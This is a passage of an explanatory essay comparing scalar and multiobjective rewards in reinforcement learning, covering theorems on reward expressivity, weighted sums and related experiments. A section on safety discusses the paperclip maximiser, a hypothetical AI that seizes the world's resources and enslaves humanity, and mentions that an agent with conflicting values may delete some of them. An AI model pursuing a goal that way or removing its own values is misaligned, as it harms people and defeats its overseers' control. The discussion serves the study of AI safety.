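The evidence about the brain is harder to interpret. Dopamine follows surprise more than reward itself, which makes it a weaker candidate for a universal reward signal than it first appears. Many kinds of success release it, but a fully expected meal releases none. It seems to signal how far the brain's prediction was off. Vamplew and colleagues also discuss the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that appears to register the value of possible rewards of different kinds. Neuroscientists have described this as a "common currency". Vamplew and colleagues accept that something like one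 may exist, but argue that the relative values of different rewards keep changing. For example, an animal values food more when it is hungry and water more when it is thirsty.

A common currency hurts the claim that an animal's objectives are irreducible. If one region puts food and water on the same scale, then something in the brain is already turning several objectives into one number. The changing exchange rate doesn't rescue the claim, because a scalar reward may depend on the state, and an animal's hunger is part of its state. One could write

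$$r = h \times \text{food} + w \times \text{water}$$

where $h$ rises with hunger and $w$ with thirst. After a day without food, $h$ might be 5 and $w$ might be 1. The exchange rate varies from hour to hour, and $r$ is still an ordinary scalar reward.

The same evidence helps the multiobjective side more as a point about design. In a comment on a 2021 forum post about safety, a reader suggested that the brain adds points to any plan that involves eating when a person is hungry, and subtracts them when the person is nauseous. On this account, the brain keeps its predictions about food separate and changes their weight when it makes a decision, so it doesn't have to relearn what food is like each time appetite changes. Multiobjective researchers recommend this arrangement, in which the agent receives a vector and combines the entries internally. The comment is one reader's model of the brain,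 though, and nobody in the exchange tested it.

Evolution is a further difficulty for Vamplew and colleagues, who grant that natural selection has a single objective, reproductive success, and that it produced animals with many drives. Silver and colleagues could cite this as support for their own claim that everything else emerges from one simple criterion in a complex world. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a machine would have to alter its own internal structure to do the same, and that designers who already know the objectives can make this unnecessary. This is sensible engineering advice, but it does not show that a scalar reward is insufficient.

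Later writers have sometimes repeated the biological argument more crudely. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) lists serotonin and endorphins alongside dopamine and infers that a single scalar cannot match the human reward system. But many signals can feed into one evaluation, as they do in Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant. The paper also notes that non-scalar rewards are complex to design, which is a more practical reason for their neglect than the biological argument. Nor do machines need to copy animals. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he treats animal learning as inspiration, not a constraint, and multiobjective researchers could do the same.

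### Pebbles, paperclips and safety

To show how much could come from a simple reward, Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might learn to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation. They meant this as an encouraging example, but it reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources and enslaves humanity.

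The resemblance is real, and "Reward is Enough" doesn't address it. But the danger comes from what the pebble reward leaves out. An agent with two separate rewards, one for pebbles and one for seashells, would be just as indifferent to people. An agent with a scalar reward of one point per pebble, minus a million for each person it injures, would at least have a reason to be careful. Safety requires designers to include the things that matter in the reward, which they can do with either a vector or a sum.

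So the safety case must be that separate rewards make it easier to include the right things and balance them well. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew et al., 2018) makes a similar argument. It proposes that designers add rewards for safety, legality and ethics to the agent's main task. Because these will sometimes conflict, as when breaking a law may be the safest thing to do, the agent needs a way to handle trade-offs.

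In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert worry that any single measure of what people want will go wrong if a powerful agent pursues it hard enough. An agent that maximises human happiness might keep everyone in a comfortable cage. If it also has to protect human autonomy, the cage becomes a bad option, and the happiness objective in turn rules out some bad ways of promoting autonomy. To make each objective an effective check on the others, they propose a utility function in which losses on any objective count for much more than gains of the same size.

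They call themselves "moderately convinced" and acknowledge several problems. The number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially, so adding more may not make the agent's behaviour easier to predict. Someone has to put the objectives on comparable scales, or one will dominate the rest. An agent whose values conflict may have an incentive to delete some of them. A very cautious agent with many objectives may never act, although they suggest this could be a useful time for it to ask a human.

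There is little experimental evidence for any of this. On a toy problem called BreakableBottles, Smith and colleagues found that their flexible trade-off solved the problem faster than a method that first secures a fixed amount of safety. Both methods were multiobjective, so the test doesn't show how a scalar agent would compare. According to the 2022 post, Vamplew and colleagues found in their work on avoiding side effects that, for some problems, a single-objective agent took much more time and effort to tune to behave safely than a multiobjective one. This compares the two kinds of agent directly, but the problems were small and the researchers had a stake in the result.

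A reader of the 2022 post wrote that people know a great deal about human values and will want to get that knowledge into AI systems, but asked what multiobjective learning adds beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into several channels. Vamplew and colleagues answered that a suitable scalar reward is very hard to specify, and that an agent trained on one may be unable to learn the best trade-off and can't adapt when values change.

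If the designers forgot about the school beside the bus route, splitting the reward into five channels won't correct the omission. But separate channels do preserve information that a single score loses, such as whether a −3 means the bus was late or hit a cyclist. With that information, an agent could tell its operator that the route on the left takes a few seconds longer but halves the risk of a collision. It could also detect an unfamiliar trade-off. In the reply's example, a parrot is loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks the two separately could detect the conflict and either call a human or shut down.

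Under the post by Smith and colleagues, a commenter asked whether the approach was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective, since one could say that the agent maximises $S(\mathbf{V})$, where $\mathbf{V}$ is the vector and $S$ is the function that combines its entries. The commenter also named two benefits that a single objective couldn't provide: a human can inspect the vector and can change $S$ while the agent is running. One of the post's authors replied that the label was largely a matter of words, but that their agent combines the objectives when it chooses an action, not when it receives a reward. Both benefits are good reasons to use vector rewards, but a person could accept them and still believe the reward hypothesis.

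### Did the belief cause the neglect?

Vamplew and colleagues worry that authors as influential as Silver and Sutton could lead other researchers to adopt the scalar approach. Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and generations of students have learned reinforcement learning from his textbook. A newcomer who reads in it that a single number can express any goal has little reason to look for an alternative.

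The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. "Reward is Enough" appeared in 2021, when multiobjective work was already a tiny share of the field, so it can't be why that share was small. Sutton's 2004 hypothesis is old enough to have contributed, but researchers were using scalar rewards long before he gave them a justification. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that the history of rewards has much more to do with how convenient they are to compute with than with what they can express. Scalar rewards suit dynamic programming, a technique from the 1950s that solves a long decision problem one step at a time, and so they fit a wide range of existing algorithms. If they are right, the hypothesis may describe the field's habits more than it caused them.

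Researchers also don't do whatever Sutton recommends. He told Patel that he was content to be out of step with his field for decades at a time, and he regards large language models as a dead end while much of the field works on little else. His co-authors Precup and Singh (under the name Satinder Baveja) were willing to question the hypothesis, and in 2021 they worked with Abel and colleagues to test what scalar rewards can express. The reply by Vamplew and his co-authors, *Scalar reward is not enough*, appeared in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. The published version had 58 citations in Scopus by April 2026, a respectable number that suggests the field was willing to hear the criticism.

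"Reward is Enough" folds multiple agents into the standard problem much as it does multiple objectives: a learner can treat the other agents as part of its environment. Yet multi-agent learning is flourishing, with far more papers than multiobjective learning at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. Evidently, a famous paper's claim that a topic reduces to the standard problem is not enough to stop researchers from studying it.

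A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested a less dramatic explanation. Basic machine learning research aims to produce algorithms that can optimise any reward function, and leaves writing that function to somebody else. Sutton's description of the reward as "arbitrary" fits this division of labour well. A researcher who works this way needn't have an opinion on whether one number can express every goal, because whoever supplied the reward function has already dealt with the trade-offs.

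## What the theorems show about scalar rewards

The claim that a scalar reward can express any goal can be proved or disproved once "express" is defined. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice may think about her task in any terms, but she has to give Bob a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, because standard algorithms assume this. The reward expresses the task if it makes Bob value behaviours as she does.

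### One policy, or a ranking of all policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markov reward can single out any fixed deterministic policy. The reward gives 0 points for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other, so the desired policy is the only one that never loses a point. Abel and colleagues note the harmless exception that no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

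This is a weak result, since Alice had to know the answer before she could write the reward. The result also covers only the best policy. Skalse and Abate point out that training rarely finds the best policy for a complex problem such as controlling a robot, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones sensibly. Alice's reward doesn't, because it only counts wrong actions. It ranks a robot that turns into traffic once above a robot that takes three harmless detours. Skalse and Abate therefore say that a reward expresses a task only if it puts all policies in the right order.

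Alice could also ask for something in between, by dividing the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues proved that for some sets of acceptable policies no Markov reward exists. One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller one has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Imagine a robot that passes two junctions on every trip and should turn left at one and right at the other. The acceptable policies are LR and RL, and the unacceptable ones are LL and RR. A Markov reward gives each turn at each junction a fixed number of points, whatever the robot does at the other junction, so

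$$V^{LR} + V^{RL} = V^{LL} + V^{RR}$$

because each side contains each of the four possible turns once. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

A vector reward solves this problem. The robot gets a point on one objective for each left turn and a point on the other for each right turn, and Alice judges it by the smaller total. LR and RL then score 1, while LL and RR score 0. Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that vector Markov rewards are strictly more expressive than scalar ones. But an ordinary scalar reward also works here if the state records the robot's first turn, because it can then give a point for turning the other way at the second junction. The example therefore shows a limitation of rewards that ignore history more than a limitation of scalar rewards.

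Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are in small random environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. Under nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. But people's goals are not random sets of policies, so the test doesn't show how often a real designer would have a goal with no suitable reward.

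Abel and colleagues also found a fast algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. However, it needs a complete description of the environment, and designers often turn to reinforcement learning because they lack one. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does during a run. Since the outcome of a policy is usually uncertain, the preference also has to cover gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions, and they formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their theorem lets the discount factor vary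 from step to step, so a scalar reward can represent more preferences than it could under the usual definition of return.

The first four conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to found the modern theory of rational choice. Because the theorem holds in both directions, anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five conditions, but multiobjective preferences often break one of them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues urge researchers to ask whether accepting all five is always appropriate.

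*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of outcomes, a person judges one better or both equally good. Judging them equally good is different from being unable to compare them. Someone who finds an apple and a banana equally good would take the apple if it came with a small coin, but someone torn between two careers may stay torn even if one paid slightly more. *Three Dogmas* gives happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, as examples of pairs that may have no common measure.

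Pareto dominance is incomplete in this way because it does not rank policies such as A (10, 0) and C (4, 4) in the earlier table. No scalar reward can represent the preferences of an operator who compares policies only by Pareto dominance.

*Transitivity* means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, must also prefer the apple to the chocolate. Bowling and colleagues consider this fairly obvious, since a coherent goal cannot produce circular preferences. Majority voting in a committee can produce them, though. Suppose three members each care about a different objective, and they vote between policies that score P (3, 2, 1), Q (1, 3, 2) and R (2, 1, 3) on those objectives. By two votes to one, Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R. Few people would want to train an agent on that preference, so requiring transitivity excludes very little that multiobjective research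 needs.

*Independence* is more controversial. It requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. The chance of chocolate is the same either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice. Yet in the Allais paradox, many people's choices change when the shared part of two gambles changes.

Maximising the worst objective can break independence too. Suppose an operator judges each policy by the smaller of its two expected amounts. Policy C (4, 4) scores 4 and policy A (10, 0) scores 0, so the operator prefers C. Now suppose the operator tosses a coin before each run and uses policy B (0, 10) on tails. Mixing A with B gives (5, 5) on average, which scores 5, while mixing C with B gives (2, 7), which scores 2. The operator now prefers the mixture with A, although both mixtures contain the same chance of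 B. This doesn't look irrational, because B does well on the objective where A scores 0, and an operator who cares about long-run averages has good reason to combine them.

Limits cause the same kind of reversal. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and show that constrained problems can break both independence and continuity. To see how independence fails, suppose the taxi's owner wants to maximize earnings while keeping average energy use at or below 12 units a day. Serving the city earns 5 and uses 10 units, while serving the airport earns 8 and uses 14, so the owner has to choose the city. But if the taxi spends every other day in the garage, the averages halve. The airport then uses only 7 units, which is within the limit, and the owner prefers it because it earns 4 while the city earns 2.5.

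Bowling and colleagues take this to show that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. A multiobjective researcher could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow, since engineers routinely set limits on average emissions and energy use. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the related point that the animal drives that don't fit a scalar reward are those that set a minimum, such as enough water, because they violate independence.

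*Continuity* requires that if you like apples best, then bananas, then chocolate, there are some odds at which a gamble between an apple and chocolate is as good as a banana for certain.

Strict priority breaks this condition. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. Suppose a risky plan would be the best of all if it were safe. Cutting its risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion still leaves it worse than every safe plan, but cutting the risk to zero makes it better than all of them, so no level of risk makes it exactly as good as a safe plan. A large penalty only approximates this preference. If the penalty for an accident is a million points, the agent will still accept a one-in-two-million chance of an accident to gain one point.

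Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if a preference meets the other three classical conditions but not continuity, its utility is a vector. The option with the higher first entry is preferred, and each later entry matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this to sequences of decisions. If there is one unsafe outcome and ordinary trade-offs everywhere else, two numbers are enough, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if the agent stays safe. In their illustration, an agent passes up a high reward on the right because the route on the left is safer. From another starting point the two routes are equally risky, so it goes right for the higher reward.

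They also proved that such a problem keeps the most convenient property of scalar rewards. Some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is always best from every starting state. Constrained problems lack this guarantee, and their best policies may have to randomise. An engineer can therefore get simpler theory by replacing a limit with a strict priority, but only if the priority really is strict. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives nobody will trade off may be less common in practice. Most people, for example, will drive to a restaurant despite a tiny risk of a fatal accident.

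*Temporal indifference* is the condition that Bowling and colleagues added, because the classical four don't mention time. Putting the same event in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but it may not reverse the difference or create one where there was none:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\left[\,u(A) - u(B)\,\right]$$

Here $t$ is the event, $A$ and $B$ are the futures, $t \cdot A$ means the event followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is the discount factor for that event, a number from 0 to 1. For example, a traffic jam on the way home shouldn't change whether you prefer soup or pizza for dinner. Having pizza for lunch might well change it, and then the condition fails.

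The shoe seller who needs pairs also breaks this condition. In an empty shop, one left shoe and one right shoe are equally worthless. Once a left shoe has arrived, another left shoe is still worthless but a right shoe completes a pair, so the seller now prefers the right shoe. This seller counts pairs on each run. A seller who averages the deliveries over many runs before counting pairs breaks independence instead, like the operator with the coin.

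### Only weighted sums survive

Skalse and Abate find these conditions difficult to use in practice, and asked a narrower question. Suppose a designer has several Markov rewards and a rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on each. When can one Markov reward produce the same ranking, in the same environment and with the same discount factor? They proved that if any reward can, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can:

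$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

A single Markov reward can therefore reproduce a multiobjective ranking only if the ranking amounts to giving each objective a fixed weight.

The proof relies on the fact that every expected return is a linear function of the same list of counts, which record how often a policy is likely to take each action in each state (with later visits counting for less). The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If the new ranking depends only on the old returns, two policies with identical returns on every original objective must tie under the new reward. A linear function that stays fixed whenever $k$ other linear functions stay fixed must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

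Skalse and Abate apply the result to four common rules. Each has exceptions, in which the rule makes so little use of the several objectives that one reward is enough:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the most important objective, with the next one breaking ties | The lower objectives are constant, or rank policies exactly as the top one does or in exactly the reverse order |
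| Worst case | By the lowest of the expected returns | The same objective is lowest for every policy |
| Thresholds reached | By how many objectives reach their thresholds | No objective reaches its threshold under some policies and misses it under others |
| One threshold first | By the first objective until it reaches a threshold, then by the second | Both objectives rank policies identically, or the threshold never separates one policy from another |

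These exceptions matter little in practice. For example, a scalar reward could represent the preferences of a reservoir operator who puts flood safety strictly ahead of electricity only if the two objectives always agreed or always conflicted. Neither is true of a real reservoir, where some ways of running the turbines will produce more electricity at the same risk of flooding.

The theorem closely resembles a famous 1955 result in welfare economics by John Harsanyi, who considered a group of people and an observer who ranks outcomes on the group's behalf. He showed that if everyone, including the observer, satisfies the four classical axioms, and the observer is indifferent whenever every member of the group is, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, objectives take the place of the people and a scalar reward takes the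 place of the observer. Their theorem doesn't follow from Harsanyi's, though, because he assumed a finite number of outcomes and allowed every possible gamble between them, whereas an environment can have infinitely many histories and a policy can produce only some of the gambles.

Supporters of scalar rewards can also use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an agent must use a weighted sum if it ranks gambles rationally and is indifferent between gambles that are equally good on every objective. The other rules would then be mistakes, and a scalar reward should exclude them. The strength of this argument depends mostly on the independence axiom, and the coin-toss example gives at least one reason to reject that axiom when the goal concerns averages.

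The argument also holds only if everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an agent that serves several people with different beliefs about the world. They showed that, instead of using fixed weights, the agent should give more weight over time to the people whose beliefs best match what it observes.

Objectives that discount the future at different rates cause another problem, even for someone who is happy to add them up. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these totals:

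| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so it never starts work and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proved that no Markov reward can combine objectives with arbitrary discount rates while keeping the agent's plans consistent over time and meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Letting the reward depend on the past solves this problem, and Pitis's scheme for doing so needs one extra parameter for each objective.

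All these results concern exact agreement, but a designer may accept an approximation. A very large weight on safety comes close to giving it strict priority, although choosing the weight requires some idea of how large the returns can get. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a user could lose by training on the closest scalar reward, which is probably the most important question for a practitioner. If the loss is usually small, the theorems give little reason to change methods.

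### Rewards that remember

The strongest reply on behalf of scalar rewards is to drop the restriction to Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four classical axioms alone guarantee a scalar reward, provided it may depend on the whole history. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these axioms give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. The reward for a new event $t$ is then the change in utility that it causes:

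$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with the event added at the end. When the agent adds up these rewards without discounting, everything cancels except the utility of the complete history minus the utility of the empty one. The total therefore ranks histories exactly as the user does.

This works for the shoe seller. If three right shoes arrive on one step and three left shoes on the next, the reward is 0 on the first step and 3 on the second, so the total equals the number of pairs. A similar reward works for the robot at the junctions. Sutton's original wording doesn't require a Markov reward either, so one could say neither example refutes the hypothesis.

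But the reply helps only with preferences that break temporal indifference and satisfy the other four conditions. However much the agent remembers, a scalar reward still can't express a strict priority, a limit on average energy use, or a pair of outcomes that nobody can compare. Bowling and colleagues also warn that, even where the reply works, the reward generally requires complete memory of the past, which an agent with limited resources may not have. Someone also still has to write down $u$ before training, which the operator in the decision support situation can't do.

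### Expressive power and convenience

The theorems are good evidence that scalar Markov rewards can't express some reasonable goals. They are much weaker evidence about why researchers neglected the alternatives. Nobody had proved that scalar rewards were enough for every goal, so researchers can't have adopted them because of such a proof. Hausner and Harsanyi had published their results by 1955, decades before Q-learning, but Abel, Bowling, Skalse and their co-authors didn't work out what these and similar results meant for reinforcement learning until the 2020s.

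In September 2026, Abel and Ho compared the usual discounted Markov reward with ten other formal ways of describing a goal, including strict priorities, constraints, risk-sensitive goals and temporal logic. They rate eight of the ten as more expressive. But they think convenience has mattered more than expressive power in the history of rewards, and that researchers arguably chose their rules for combining rewards to make values easy to compute. Their example is average reward per step, which can express more than the discounted return but is known to be harder to compute. This is a judgement about the field's history by two people who work on goals, and they offer no survey or archival study to support it.

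## Why adding up the objectives is the default, and what it misses

The weighted sum is the most convenient way to combine objectives. It is also essentially the only way that a single Markov reward can reproduce, according to Skalse and Abate's theorem. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) say in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that a common approach to problems with several objectives is to combine the rewards into one number, for instance with a weighted sum, and then use standard reinforcement learning.

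### Why the sum costs nothing to adopt

The designer cares about the weighted total, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights. The agent receives a weighted reward at each step. These two quantities agree:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1})\right] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \,\mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi$$

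The weights can move outside the sum and the average because they are fixed numbers, and multiplying before adding gives the same result as multiplying afterwards. With a weight of one half on each good, the agent that earned (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next scores 1.5 on each step, for a sum of 3. Its total of (3, 3) also scores 3. For the shoe seller, who takes the smaller number, scoring each step and then adding gave 0, while scoring the total gave 3.

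Adding up the objectives with fixed weights produces an ordinary Markov decision process. The Bellman equation holds, and some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. Every algorithm, proof and code library for scalar rewards still applies, and the designer only has to change the reward code. When the weights are known, the only reason Roijers and colleagues see to use a multiobjective method is that the separate values may be easier to estimate than their sum in large problems, where the agent has to approximate them.

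Adding up the objectives is so common that people can overlook that there are several. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) creates multiobjective test problems from four standard simulated-robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, by separating the existing rewards into their components. Adding the components up gives back the usual scalar reward. Anyone who trains a robot on the standard version is therefore already trading off several objectives, using weights that somebody else chose.

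The ease of adding up objectives may help to explain why multi-agent learning flourishes while multiobjective learning doesn't. Both can be reduced to the standard problem of one agent with one reward. But if an agent treats the other agents as part of its environment, that environment keeps changing as they learn, and the usual guarantees no longer hold. Combining objectives into a weighted sum keeps all the guarantees. That is a mathematical fact, but its effect on what researchers choose to study is an inference. It also can't be the whole explanation, because researchers in multiobjective optimisation can use a weighted sum too, and they still publish thousands of papers a year.

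### Why policy C never wins

Suppose the designer of the earlier example puts a weight of $w$ on the first good and $1 - w$ on the second. The four policies score as follows:

| Policy | Amounts | Score | $w = 0.2$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | $10w$ | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| B | (0, 10) | $10(1-w)$ | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

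Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at least 0.5, so the better of A and B always scores at least 5. C scores 4 whatever the weights, so it never wins. Yet no other policy dominates C, and it is the one the shoe seller wants.

A designer who doesn't know this could waste a lot of time tuning $w$. With $w = 0.8$, the agent learns A and delivers none of the second good. The natural response is to lower $w$, but the agent keeps learning A until $w$ falls below 0.5, then switches to B and delivers none of the first good. No weight produces a compromise, although one is available.

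The reason is geometric. If we plot each policy as a point, with the first good on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, policies with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the score means sliding this line away from the origin until it touches the last available point. The line can only stop at points where the front bulges outwards. C lies in a hollow, below the straight line from A to B, so the sliding line always reaches A or B after passing C. If C delivered (6, 6), it would lie beyond the line from A to B and would win whenever $w$ was between 0.4 and 0.6.

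Researchers call a front with such hollows non-convex, or concave if it curves inwards all the way. If every weight is positive, the weighted sum never selects a dominated policy such as D, so any policy it returns is a reasonable choice for somebody. But it leaves out every policy in a hollow, and the designer gets no warning that those policies exist.

### Hollows in an experiment

Shah and Jeewa tested how much this matters in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. Their first problem was a version of the submarine task in which deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. This version has ten undominated solutions, one for each treasure, and a concave front. They trained a multiobjective form of Q-learning separately for 11 weight settings, from all the weight on one objective to all on the other in steps of 0.1. Each run lasted 400,000 time steps, and they repeated the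 experiment ten times.

Researchers compared weighted sums with the Chebyshev function, which scores a result by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. This function can select policies in hollows of the trade-off curve. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and B but 3 for C, so the function selects C. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs in one run and keeps them in memory.

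| Method | Solutions found (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 |
| Chebyshev | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 |

The weighted sum found only the two ends of the front, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. The other nine weight settings found nothing new. A finer grid of weights wouldn't have helped, because no weights can select a treasure in the hollow part of the front. Pareto Q-learning also settled faster, after about 60,000 steps, while the other two methods needed about 150,000.

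The Chebyshev result suggests that the hollow isn't the only problem. The Chebyshev function could have selected the missing treasures, but it found only one more than the weighted sum. Q-learning relies on scores that add up from step to step, and Chebyshev scores don't. Shah and Jeewa also saw both methods find solutions during training and then lose them, and they could not fully explain why.

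The order reversed on their second problem, Four-Room, in which an agent collects shapes of three kinds, each with its own reward, and nobody knows the true front. With 64 weight settings and 800,000 steps, the weighted sum found 12 solutions and the Chebyshev function found 9, according to the table of results (the text has 14 and 11). Pareto Q-learning couldn't run because the problem has too many combinations of states and actions to fit in its memory.

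The study covers two small problems, and the submarine task is a standard test whose designers deliberately made the front concave. The study confirms that weighted sums miss solutions in concave regions, but it can't show how often real problems have such regions. A practitioner could reasonably take the Four-Room result as a reason to keep using weighted sums, because the more sophisticated formula did worse there and the multi-policy method didn't run.

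### Small changes in weight, large changes in outcome

With a weighted sum, a small change in the weights can also switch the best policy to a very different one. When the weight on the first objective is $w = 0.49$, the best policy is B, which delivers (0, 10). At $w = 0.51$ it is A, which delivers (10, 0). The winning score is 5.1 in both cases, so a designer who watches only the score would see no difference. The best policy changes only when $w$ crosses 0.5, so moving $w$ from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect on the choice.

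The outcome can jump even without a hollow. If C were at (6, 6), the outcome would jump from B to C at a weight of 0.4 and from C to A at 0.6. Whenever an agent has a finite number of policies to choose from, its behaviour stays the same over a range of weights and then changes abruptly. This can waste training runs, as in the Four-Room experiment, where 64 runs produced about a dozen different solutions.

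The jumps also make learning harder for algorithms that train one neural network to handle every possible weight. The network takes the weights as input and has to learn the best values for each setting, but near a jump, two almost identical inputs have very different correct outputs. Lu, Herman and Yu blame this for the unstable training they saw in earlier algorithms.

Units make the weights even harder to interpret. Suppose we measure both goods in kilograms, then switch the second to grams. B now delivers (0, 10,000), and A scores higher only if $w$ is above 0.999. A weight of 0.9 on the first good looks like a strong preference for it, but the agent still picks B and delivers none of it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe a vacuuming robot whose designers must weigh square feet of floor against kilowatt-hours of electricity, and say that practitioners would have to find the weights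 by trial and error.

### Tossing a coin between A and B

The weighted sum is right to reject C if the agent may randomise and only averages matter. Choosing between A and B by coin toss before each run gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than C on both objectives, so C is dominated.

The same method works for every hollow, because a hollow by definition lies below a straight line between two policies, and an agent can reach any point on that line by mixing the two in different proportions. An operator who wants (7, 3) can use A on 70% of runs and B on the rest. The mixed policies should be neighbours on the front. If a policy worth (6, 6) were available, using it would be better than tossing a coin between A and B.

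Roijers and colleagues therefore concede that someone who has the best deterministic policies for every set of weights can construct everything else by mixing them. The full Pareto front is needed only when the trade-off is unknown in advance, the utility function may not be a weighted sum, and the policy has to be deterministic. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had made this explicit, although the Pareto front is the usual goal in multiobjective research.

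Tossing a coin before each run is a rather artificial policy. Modern algorithms usually train a stochastic policy, which draws an action at random at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Lu, Herman and Yu proved that these policies also fill the hollows in the set of reachable value vectors. For problems with finitely many states and actions and an endless, discounted run, that set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. So every undominated value vector has the highest score for some choice of weights.

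They say this corrects a belief researchers had held for more than a decade, that the set of reachable values is irregular and weighted sums therefore can't find all the good policies. They also point out that the result follows from work on constrained decision processes in the 1980s and 1990s, which used the same counts of actions as Skalse and Abate's proof. So the theory needed to defend weighted sums was available long before most of the criticism of them.

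However, the proof shows only that a policy has the highest score for some weights, not that an algorithm will find it. At $w = 0.5$, A, B and every mixture of them score 5. An operator who wants (7, 3) has to set $w$ to exactly 0.5, and may then get any of these policies because their scores are tied. At any other weight, the best policy is A or B. Many algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which rules out the mixtures. In an example with two states and two actions, Lu, Herman and Yu show that deterministic policies reach only the corners of the front and that nearly all weights lead to a corner.

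Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} + \alpha f(\pi(s))\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $f$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices in state $s$ (in this case, entropy), $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so every objective receives the same bonus. The bonus bends the straight edges of the front slightly outwards. Each set of weights then has a single best result, which changes smoothly with the weights.

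The effect is easy to calculate for an agent that chooses once between A and B. With an entropy bonus, it should choose A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20w - 10)/\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the share of runs with A no longer jumps as $w$ changes. It is 50% at $w = 0.5$, about 52% at $w = 0.51$ and 73% at $w = 0.6$. An operator who wants A on 70% of runs can set $w$ to about 0.585.

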